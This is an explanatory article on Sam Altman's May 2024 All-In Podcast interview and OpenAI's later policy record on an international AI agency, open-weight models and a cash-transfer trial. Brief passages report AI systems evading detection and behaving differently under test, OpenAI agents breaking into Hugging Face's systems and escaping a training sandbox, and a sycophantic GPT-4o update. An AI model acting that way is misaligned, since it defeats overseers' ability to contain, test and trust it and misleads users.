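# Sam Altman on the All-In Podcast, May 2024: an international AI agency, open source and the board crisis

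## The interview and its setting

The All-In Podcast's *In conversation with Sam Altman* (2024) is an hour-long interview with the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. The podcast, a business and technology show with four hosts, released it on 10 May 2024. Altman took questions about OpenAI's next models, copyright, regulation, and the five days in November 2023 when the company's board dismissed him and then agreed to take him back. Few people had more influence over the direction of AI. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority noted a widely held view that OpenAI led the field in large AI models and had the best ones then available.

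Altman had been president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches new companies, from 2014 to 2019. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, according to the biography in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). (The podcast's introduction gives 2016, which is wrong.)

Altman's four interviewers are technology investors whose biographies appear on the All-In Podcast website. Jason Calacanis moderates the show and manages a fund. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, runs the investment firm Social Capital and an AI company called 8090. David Sacks was PayPal's founding chief operating officer and is a partner at Craft Ventures. He advised the White House on AI from January 2025 to March 2026. David Friedberg heads Ohalo Genetics and The Production Board, which starts and funds companies in food, farming and the life sciences. The four began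 recording when the pandemic stopped their weekly poker game.

Altman had played poker with the hosts, and Calacanis had known him for almost 20 years, since Altman was building a phone app called Loopt. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, backed both men and then included them in its first group of "scouts", who invest small sums on the firm's behalf. Altman invested in the payments company Stripe and Calacanis in Uber. The familiarity shows in the questions. When Altman explained that he held no shares in OpenAI, Sacks asked why the board didn't just give him a big grant of options "like you deserve".

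### OpenAI's structure in May 2024

A nonprofit charity, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the business. It wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the for-profit subsidiary that built and sold the models. The nonprofit's board therefore had final authority over strategy and could dismiss the chief executive. Unusually, investors' returns from the subsidiary were capped at a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit.

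OpenAI (2024) has said that it adopted this arrangement because of cost. Cash donations had brought in $137 million, but by 2019 the company estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. No donor was going to supply that much. The company itself defines AGI in more commercial terms, as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

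Most of the money came from Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA kept the 2021 figure confidential but gave the total as $13 billion, which leaves about $2 billion for that year. Microsoft received no seat on any OpenAI board in return, and its votes as an investor covered only the usual financial protections. At the time of the interview it could send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit board, a right it acquired in December 2023 and gave up in July 2024. Altman had rejoined that board in March 2024.

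Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI, but OpenAI depended on it heavily. Microsoft was the exclusive supplier of the computing power that OpenAI used to train and run its AI models, and it held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with an exception for AGI. How far this dependence undermined the formal structure is disputed. In the Harvard Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence* cites the way Microsoft and the staff forced Altman's return in 2023 as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. The CMA opened an investigation because of those events. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. That conclusion relied on changes made after the interview, which had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power.

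Altman told the hosts that he owned no shares mainly because the nonprofit board needed a majority of disinterested directors, people with no financial stake in the company. He said he now wished he had taken some equity, if only to stop people looking for a hidden motive. OpenAI has since replaced that structure. Under terms announced on 28 October 2025 and set out in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit still appoints its directors and initially held 26% of it, compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft.

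### The week of the interview

Altman often spoke in public around this time. Stanford posted a talk of his on 1 May, and in a transcript from Brookings (2024), dated 7 May, he discusses how OpenAI watches for misuse of its tools. On 8 May OpenAI published the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Altman said on the podcast that it had come out "yesterday", so he and the hosts probably recorded on 9 May, a day before the episode's release.

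The episode appeared on 10 May 2024, three days before OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation with little delay. The interview gave little sign that the announcement was so close. When Calacanis complained that talking to ChatGPT felt like using a CB radio, Altman agreed that the voice feature was slow and clunky and said only that OpenAI would make it much better. As he left, he offered to return after the next major launch, when he could speak more directly. His vagueness about a product is therefore poor evidence that it was far off.

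On 14 May Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced he was leaving. Sutskever had sat on the board that dismissed Altman. Jan Leike, his co-lead on the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned at the same time. A few days later Leike said publicly that safety had been losing out to products at the company. The hosts had not asked Altman about the safety staff who still worked for him, though they had asked about his former board.

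### The hour in order

The All-In Podcast show notes divide the interview into five chapters. The first (2:28) opens with Sacks asking when GPT-5 would arrive. Altman gave no date and wasn't sure OpenAI would use the name. Palihapitiya asked why the company kept its models closed, and Altman saw a place for both open and closed ones. They all said "open source" but were discussing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

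Palihapitiya also asked what would relieve the shortage of Nvidia's chips. Altman answered that making a model twice as efficient is as good as having twice the compute, then discussed the other bottlenecks, which were chip factories, fast memory, building permits and electricity. He was vaguer about devices. He had been discussing ideas with Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone, but he had no interest in a cheaper phone, and a new device would need a new way of interacting with a computer, which he had not yet found.

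The second chapter (21:56) is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and how they would affect companies such as Uber and DoorDash, whose value lies partly in their apps. Altman hoped for apps that people and AI systems could use equally well, so that a customer could watch an assistant click through a food order and stop it when it went wrong. He said that models capable of reasoning were missing "across the board". If OpenAI could solve reasoning in general, he expected that connecting it to chemistry or biology would be manageable, but he told Friedberg that this was intuition without science behind it.

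After a chapter on copyright (33:01), the conversation turned to regulation (42:02). Altman proposed an international agency to safety-test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. One danger he had in mind was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human work. Calacanis raised the objection of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve established firms instead of restraining them. The same chapter covered universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, and Altman's alternative of universal basic compute, in which everyone would receive a share of an advanced model's compute to use, sell or give away. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says the AI revolution should face regulations* led with the agency, while Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI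 in the Hands of the People* took its headline from basic compute.

Palihapitiya introduced the last chapter (52:23) as "the gossip part of this". It covers Altman's account of his firing, with some discussion of his outside deals and how he ran the company. He said OpenAI had put nearly everyone to work on GPT-4 while Google's laboratory DeepMind was spreading its people over many projects. Altman left at about 1:05:30, and the hosts continued without him for the rest of the 103-minute episode.

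### The assistant and the artist

Altman's clearest statement about what he wanted from AI comes at about 20:00, just before the chapter on agents. He described one design as an extension of the user, a "ghost" or "alter ego" that answers email in the user's name without saying so. He preferred a separate entity, like "a great senior employee". He valued such employees because "they'll push back on me" and will sometimes decline a request or explain its consequences first, unlike a sycophant. OpenAI did not reliably build what he described. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable, and it blamed training that had given too much weight to users' short-term approval. People tend to reward agreement, so a company that trains a model on what users like will get some sycophancy unless it works to prevent it.

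On copyright, Calacanis asked what was fair to artists whose work goes into a model. Altman thought OpenAI had a reasonable position under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. He described a range of cases, from a system learning mathematics from the internet, which hardly anyone objects to, to one producing art in the style or likeness of a particular artist. He expected the argument to move away from training data and towards "what happens at inference time", when someone asks a finished model for something. His example was a user requesting a song in the style of Taylor Swift from a model that has never been trained on her songs but may have read about her and her themes. He asked whether the model should comply and, if so, how she would get paid. He suggested that artists might opt in or out, and mentioned the economics of sampling in music as a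 place to start.

Friedberg objected that human musicians also learn from other people's songs without paying royalties. Altman agreed about learning, but said his point was about requests that exploit an artist's name. He also did not think that using training data without copyright problems would settle everything. He had asked some musicians to imagine a music model trained only on work that OpenAI had paid 10,000 musicians to make. He said they could find no objection in principle, but something about it still bothered them. OpenAI had decided to stay out of music for the time being, partly because it didn't know where to draw such lines.

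The prediction is plausible, though it separates training from output, and plaintiffs have good reason to challenge both together. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 both for training on its articles and because ChatGPT could reproduce passages from them. Calacanis gave a smaller example from his own experience, in which OpenAI's image generator had refused to draw Darth Vader but would turn his bulldogs into Sith Lords. Altman conceded that the Model Spec could not set the exact limit in every case.

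### What kind of evidence this is

After Altman left, Calacanis told listeners that the show's guests do not see the questions beforehand or edit the transcript, and that no subject is off limits. He said nobody had asked about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI because Altman would not have been able to comment, and Sacks added that time was short. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, had sued that February. About a minute later, Calacanis named Musk as a speaker at the podcast's next conference. *The ‘All-In’ Hosts Make the Leap from Investors to Influencers*, by the journalist Julia Black, describes the show as a way for its hosts to take the microphone back from a critical press.

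The questioners were friendly, and Altman's answers were unscripted. Because they were unscripted, the interview is good evidence of what he was prepared to say in May 2024, and fairly good evidence of his preferences. It is much weaker evidence for his claims about events, though it is easy to treat those claims as established once he has made them. For example, Altman remarked that any chip or device company would belong to OpenAI and not to him, and within minutes Calacanis was calling this "breaking news" based only on Altman's word.

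Quotations from the interview also need care because the available transcripts are machine-made. One, produced by OpenAI's speech-recognition software Whisper, reads more cleanly but has no speaker labels. The other numbers the speakers (Altman is SPEAKER_05) but gets more words wrong, such as "sick event" for "sycophant". Some errors change the meaning. When Altman discusses ways to put AI in people's hands, one transcript has "here's the way to have at it" and the other has "here's the weights have added". He almost certainly said "here's the weights, have at it", a remark about open-weight models. Wording that appears in both transcripts is safer to quote but can still be wrong. In both, Altman rejects the idea of a "magic AGI in the sky" that invents the future and ends up "showing it down upon us". Slashdot has "showering", which is surely right.

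## An international agency to test the most powerful models: the proposal and the policy record

When the All-In Podcast's hosts asked Altman about regulation, and California's bills in particular, he said he would prefer "some sort of international agency" to look at the most powerful systems and ensure "reasonable safety testing". Most of what he had seen from California concerned him, and he had "a general fear" of every state acting separately. He expected frontier models to become "capable of causing significant global harm" fairly soon, and certainly within decades. He compared them to nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, where one country's mistake can hurt many others.

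Altman first named the dangers that a system might escape human control or recursively improve itself. He later added the danger of a model that could design and deploy a bioweapon on its own. He was concerned with whether a model was technically capable of these things, even if nobody meant to use it that way. GPT-4 was not capable of them, and although he expected some things to go wrong with models of that strength, he did not worry that they would cause a catastrophe.

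The test would cover the outputs a model produces when a tester gives it a task. Altman dismissed proposals for officials to audit a company's source code or examine a model's weights, its learned parameters, "one by one". He wanted an agency to set the tests because he thought even world experts could not write a detailed law that would still be right in 12 or 24 months.

That is a good reason to keep technical tests out of a statute, but an agency still needs a law or a treaty to give it powers, and somebody has to decide what happens to a model that fails. Altman did not say, and the hosts did not ask, who could block a release or why a government would let an international body test its leading companies' models.

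### Nuclear inspectors and aircraft

The nuclear comparison suggests the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors mostly keep track of nuclear material. States declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold and where, and the inspectors check those declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so the inspectors know what quantity to worry about. A reactor does not need their safety certification before it can operate. If a state cheats, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

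Testing a model's outputs has little in common with this. Computing power is a better parallel because it is physical, expensive and hard to hide. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had drawn that parallel in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where they suggested that tracking compute and energy use might make an international authority workable.

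Altman's other example was the aeroplane. He said he boards without thinking about the aircraft and just assumes it will be safe. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft before the public uses it, which is closer to what he had in mind, but they examine much more than its performance. America's Federal Aviation Administration reviews the design and engineering calculations as well as the flight tests, and approves the factory separately. For flight software, it can examine the developer's requirements, test records and code. The example therefore supports some of the inspection that Altman was arguing against.

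Testing outputs alone is also riskier with AI than with an aircraft wing, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist, told the Security Council in September 2026 that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI now examines more than final answers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), described monitoring everything the company's Astra model does during a task, including its chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

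Researchers have disagreed about an IAEA for AI since Altman first suggested one. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued in 2023 that nuclear safeguards depend on a well-defined material and that AI has no equivalent. Defenders can reply that advanced chips come close, since very few companies can make them. This scarcity helps an inspector find a large training run, but not a copy of a finished model. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was open to an IAEA for AI in 2023.

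Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different design that year in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their organisation would certify countries' AI regulation, while national regulators oversaw the companies. Member states would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries, or to buy products that relied on those countries' AI. These trade restrictions would give governments a reason to comply, which Altman's version lacked, but would be hard to sustain if a major power stayed out. The United States and China remain divided over whether AI needs global guardrails, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). In September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Sacks was then advising the White House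 on AI.

### Regulatory capture and the cost line

Calacanis raised the main objection, that OpenAI had the money to lobby and had spent a lot of time with politicians, while the startups the hosts invest in could not afford to deal with a regulator. Altman answered that the agency could look only at models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion or $100 billion. "I'd be fine with that," he said, and he didn't think it would burden startups at all. He volunteered that regulatory capture had become "super bad" in other industries and that even slightly too much regulation would be a mistake.

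These are prices for the machine, and training a model on it costs much less. If a company writes off a $10 billion computer over four years (1,461 days), the computer loses about $6.8 million in value a day, and a 100-day training run that uses all of it costs about $0.7 billion. On the same assumptions, a run on a $100 billion computer costs about $7 billion. Electricity and staff would add to these figures, and a run that used only part of the machine would cost less.

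No ordinary startup was near either threshold in 2024, but the leading developers have since passed the lower one, $10 billion. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so $10 billion buys about 170 to 200 megawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was planned at about 1.2 gigawatts, which would cost $60 billion to $72 billion at Huang's prices. That is above Altman's lower figure but below his higher one. He offered the two almost interchangeably, but the choice between them determines whether the agency would have any models to test.

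A threshold set in dollars has other problems. Taken literally, it covers a trivial model trained on an expensive machine and misses a dangerous one that someone has learned to train cheaply. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier.

This only partly answers Calacanis. It protects small companies from the paperwork but does not stop the few firms above the threshold from shaping the tests, which they would be well placed to do because they employ many of the people who understand the models. In October 2025 Sacks, by then working at the White House, made a similar accusation against Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, saying it was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

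### California's SB 1047

The most prominent California bill at the time was SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. Friedberg said the California bill and some federal proposals would require the federal government to audit a model's software and weights and give its "checkmark" before release. That was wrong about SB 1047 as it stood in May 2024. It was a state bill that required developers to assess the safety of their own models and certify compliance to a new state office under penalty of perjury. The state's attorney general could sue over violations. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not require government approval before release.

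Friedberg's claim was better supported at the federal level, where Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published a framework in 2023 under which an independent body would license advanced models. Altman did not correct the description of the California bill. He agreed that there were "a lot of crazy proposals out there" and explained why he preferred an agency.

The final version of SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, at a cost above $100 million. On the assumptions used above, a $100 million training run corresponds to a computer costing about $1.5 billion. Altman's lower threshold was therefore about seven times as high as California's, and his upper threshold nearly 70 times. The bill also required outside audits from 2026 and, from 2027, yearly updates by a state agency to the definition of a covered model. This partly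 addressed his worry that rules would be outdated in 12 months.

OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That objection applies more strongly to Altman's threshold.

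OpenAI's opposition fits what Altman had said on the podcast about states. It fits less well with his professed interest in testing, since neither the federal rules Kwon preferred nor the international agency existed.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

Altman had asked for stronger powers before the interview. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that America should create an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Six days later, in the essay with Brockman and Sutskever, he called for "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", which could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies would begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and individual countries would follow. OpenAI wanted models below a high threshold to be exempt from licences and audits. By the time of the podcast, Altman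 had dropped the inspections and audits from his proposal and kept only the tests.

Altman moved further away in May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 testimony in favour of licensing, since a licence that an agency can refuse is a form of approval. That November, OpenAI asked in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) for minimal new burdens on almost all uses of AI at around the existing level of capability. The company expected to work with the agencies of several countries on bioterrorism and self-improving AI if superintelligence arrived quickly, but it did not propose a new agency.

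In June 2026, Altman described a broader role for an international body. In *Built for broad benefit*, he and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that they had "long believed" in an eventual international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). One of its goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary. On the podcast, Altman had talked about testing individual models but not about slowing the whole field.

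OpenAI's proposals for American law were more modest. Its federal blueprint, also from June, provides for common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting, but gives the government no power to block a release. In the Financial Times in July, Altman proposed a forum led by the United States. By September Lehane was calling for mandatory national rules for the "handful" of laboratories at the frontier. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, and said a recent jump in capabilities had changed the company's mind. He hoped the states would converge on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt. Such convergence would partly address Altman's worry in 2024 that each state would make its own rules.

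On 23 September 2026 Altman addressed the UN Security Council at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that he asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted incidents reported rapidly. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He left open who would judge that case. Bengio went further at the same meeting and called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

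The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that a few weeks later Altman described three possible paths to his staff. The fullest account is Long Yue's Chinese summary of that report, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* (2026). Altman leaned towards an IAEA-like body that would enforce safety standards. Another path was to merge the main laboratories into something like CERN, the European physics centre. In the third, a single company would achieve recursive self-improvement first and use its wealth to deprive everyone else of computing power, which he called obviously bad. He said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote, but could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime. This evidence is second-hand and comes from unnamed people, but it matches what he had signed in June, and he had less reason to perform for employees than for senators.

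His most recent proposal relies on the companies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words.

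Perplexity is closer to what worries Altman than the price of a computer is. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, as Faisal (2026) noted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Faisal also pointed out that the post does not mention governments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found no initial limit in the post, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for a company that breaks the rules. Altman left much the same gaps on the podcast.

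Throughout these years Altman has wanted strict oversight for a few extremely capable systems and very little for everything else, and he has repeatedly returned to international coordination. His views on enforcement have been much less consistent. He supported licences in 2023 and opposed prior approval in 2025, and in 2026 he wanted the world to be able to slow down but did not say who could order it to. This pattern suits a company that would rather face strict rules later than now. It also fits a sincere belief that the dangerous models had not yet arrived, and OpenAI's support for mandatory rules in 2026, once its models had become much stronger, is evidence for that reading.

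### The laboratories' own standards body

While governments disagreed, OpenAI announced on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026) explained in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. It would support independent evaluators working inside each laboratory, though Long reports that the companies disagree about whether it should test models itself or pay others to do so.

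FINRA can fine and expel brokers because American law requires most brokerage firms to join it and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies are forming their safety group without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A company that disliked the group's rules could presumably leave.

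The plan is also close to what Calacanis feared, with three of the strongest companies writing standards for their own industry. Lehane says that industry standards would complement mandatory law, not replace it, and Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in incumbents. Voluntary rules may still be better than none, especially if they give evaluators access that no law yet guarantees, but they are a weak substitute for an agency that can compel a company to have its models tested.

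### Altman's own conditions

Altman tied his proposed agency to capabilities he expected in the future, and in biology these have partly arrived. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI did this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could provide such help. Altman's example, a model that autonomously designs and deploys a weapon, would also require much more capability than helping a novice.

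Lehane wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". He added that AI agents could already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Altman and Pachocki thought that AI systems, working with human researchers, might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

Escape is the condition OpenAI's models have come closest to meeting. In July 2026, during an internal test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got out of its training sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Neither incident was a catastrophe or led to an agent improving itself, but Altman wanted international testing for any model with "a reasonable chance of posing a threat". No international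 body yet has the authority to require such testing.

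## Open source, GPT-5 and universal basic compute: later releases and a cash trial

Altman told the All-In Podcast that he wanted international tests for only the most powerful AI systems. He also wanted AI tools to be free or cheap so that people could use them to "go kind of invent the future". He discussed three ways to spread the benefits of AI: a free version of ChatGPT, models that anyone can download, and perhaps one day a share of computing power for everyone. What he said about the first two can be checked against OpenAI's later releases. A cash trial he helped fund offers some evidence about the third.

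### GPT-5 and the free version

Sacks had heard that GPT-5 would launch in the summer of 2024. Altman was unsure about the name because he expected AI to stop arriving in numbered jumps. GPT-4 had improved a lot since its release in March 2023, and he called that "a better hint of what the world looks like". He thought steady improvement would also be easier for society to adapt to. When Friedberg asked whether this meant an end to long training cycles, Altman said one could imagine continuing to train the same model.

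Altman was wrong to doubt the name GPT-5. OpenAI released a model under that name on 7 August 2025, a year later than rumoured, and the GPT-6 series followed in 2026. Altman mentioned "GPT-7" later in the same 2024 interview.

His forecast of steady improvement proved partly right. Much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 reached users through models released in between, and OpenAI followed GPT-5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2 before the end of 2025. But one of the models in between, o1, was a jump. OpenAI previewed it in September 2024 and had trained it to reason at length before answering. It solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. OpenAI considered the change big enough to restart its model numbering at one.

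Altman's point about adaptation also has some support. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT overnight. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and complained, and within days the company restored it for paying customers.

Altman said it made him sad that OpenAI had not worked out how to give free users a model at the level of GPT-4, which was "very expensive" to run. Within days of the interview, OpenAI offered GPT-4o to free users with usage limits. Altman must have known on the podcast that GPT-4o was coming. Free users also had access to GPT-5 from its launch, again with limits.

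He also said that OpenAI didn't run advertisements on the free version or try to make money from it. That was true in May 2024, and the same month he told an audience at Harvard that he thought of advertising as a last resort. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in America on the free version and its cheapest subscription. Altman had not promised the hosts never to run them, but he had cited their absence as evidence of why OpenAI gave ChatGPT away, which he can no longer do. Advertising does help pay for free access, so it is compatible with his aim of reaching as many people as possible.

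### Safety or money

Calacanis said that OpenAI had first said AI was too important for one company to own, so it had to be open, and later that AI was too dangerous for everyone to see, so it had to be closed. He said a cynic would call that "a capitalistic move" and asked how the company had reached its decision.

Altman did not say whether the reason was safety or money. He answered that OpenAI had released ChatGPT so that the world could see what was happening, and that the free version had given people useful tools and made them think about AI. He said OpenAI was "fumbling our way through this" and would probably "change strategy many more times".

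OpenAI had already said more directly elsewhere that both reasons applied. When it offered GPT-3 in 2020 only as a paid service, it said that the revenue would fund research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of how it had built the model. Calacanis also arguably overstated the original promise. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published two months before the interview, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit. Altman's answer about free access follows the same reasoning, but free users of ChatGPT depend on OpenAI in a way that people with their own copy of a model do not.

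Meta had released its open-weight model Llama 3 three weeks earlier, and Sacks thought it was "in the ballpark" of GPT-4. Speaking as an investor, he asked how OpenAI would stay ahead. Altman replied that the company was trying to make a "useful intelligence layer", of which the model was only one part, rather than the smartest set of weights it could. It would have to keep customers as any business does, with a great product at a great price.

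This was a reasonable commercial forecast. ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, while free alternatives multiplied. But Palihapitiya had just given an example that counts against it. Devin, an AI agent that writes software, had impressed people that spring, and within weeks volunteers published an open imitation that he considered almost as good. They had copied the product around the model, the part Altman expected to protect OpenAI.

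### The open-weight models of 2025

Altman told the hosts that OpenAI had "open sourced some stuff" and would do more. It had released the weights of Whisper, its speech-recognition software, but no language model's weights since GPT-2's in 2019. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Later that month Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority.

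Altman announced an open-weight model in March and postponed it indefinitely in July over safety concerns, as heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* recounts. A company can correct or withdraw a model it runs itself but cannot recall downloaded weights, so before release OpenAI ran what The Decoder describes as "worst-case fine-tuning". It trained a version of the model to be good at dangerous tasks in biology and cyberattacks, as a malicious user might. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability. Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI set the threshold and made the release decision itself.

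OpenAI released two models on 5 August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) puts its performance close to that of o4-mini, a small commercial reasoning model released in April. Both models handle only text, and OpenAI said they were more prone to making things up than its bigger models. Fortune (2025) noted that the training data and the methods behind OpenAI's most advanced models remained secret. GPT-5, which OpenAI kept closed, came out two days after the open models.

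OpenAI's smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, comes close to the open model Altman had wanted on the podcast, one "as good as it can be" that would run on his phone. He had said that someone would make one but did not know whether it would be OpenAI. The model has 21 billion parameters, most of them stored in about half a byte each, and needs 16 gigabytes of memory. Jackson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019* that it could run on a laptop or a "powerful phone", but few phones had that much memory. Apple's best at the time, the iPhone 16 Pro, had 8 gigabytes.

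This evidence doesn't settle Calacanis's question, but it makes a purely safety-based explanation hard to believe. Safety concerns delayed the release by some weeks, but competition from China seems to have had more influence on the decision to release. Competition had also been one of OpenAI's earlier reasons for secrecy.

Sacks was right that open models were catching up, but they were not yet as close as he thought. GPT-4 was more than a year old when Llama 3 appeared, so even matching it would have left open models a year behind. The research group Epoch AI put the typical lag at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind the best closed ones. Altman had begun to say that OpenAI would stay "pretty far ahead" but wisely changed it to a hope.

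### A thousand dollars a month

When Calacanis raised the subject of AI and jobs, Altman described a trial of unconditional cash payments he had started planning in 2016, around when he began taking AI seriously. He said he was not a "super fan" of most government policies for poor people, and believed people given money "would make good decisions". According to CBS News, he wanted to know in 2016 whether recipients would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, and whether they would be happy.

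OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab that Altman backed, ran the study. He gave $14 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food*. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports that $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments came from OpenAI, through OpenResearch. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick flattering results.

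Researchers recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty line. They chose 1,000 at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants did not have to work, look for work or answer the surveys to be paid. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

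*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; last revised January 2026) reports the main results on work. Income here excludes the payments.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's yearly income | $33,500 | −$1,800 |
| Household's yearly income | $48,200 | −$3,200 |
| Share of recipients employed | 63% | −4.1 points |
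| Recipient's weekly hours of work | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| Weekly hours, recipient and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 |
| Household's monthly spending, from surveys | $4,169 | +$284 |

Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the control group, so after the fall in earnings their households were about $8,200 a year better off. They spent most of the extra free time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 58 cents. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but there was no significant increase in new businesses. Their partners cut their hours by about as much as they did. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that partners were also less likely to win a promotion, though other household members were more likely to be in education or training.

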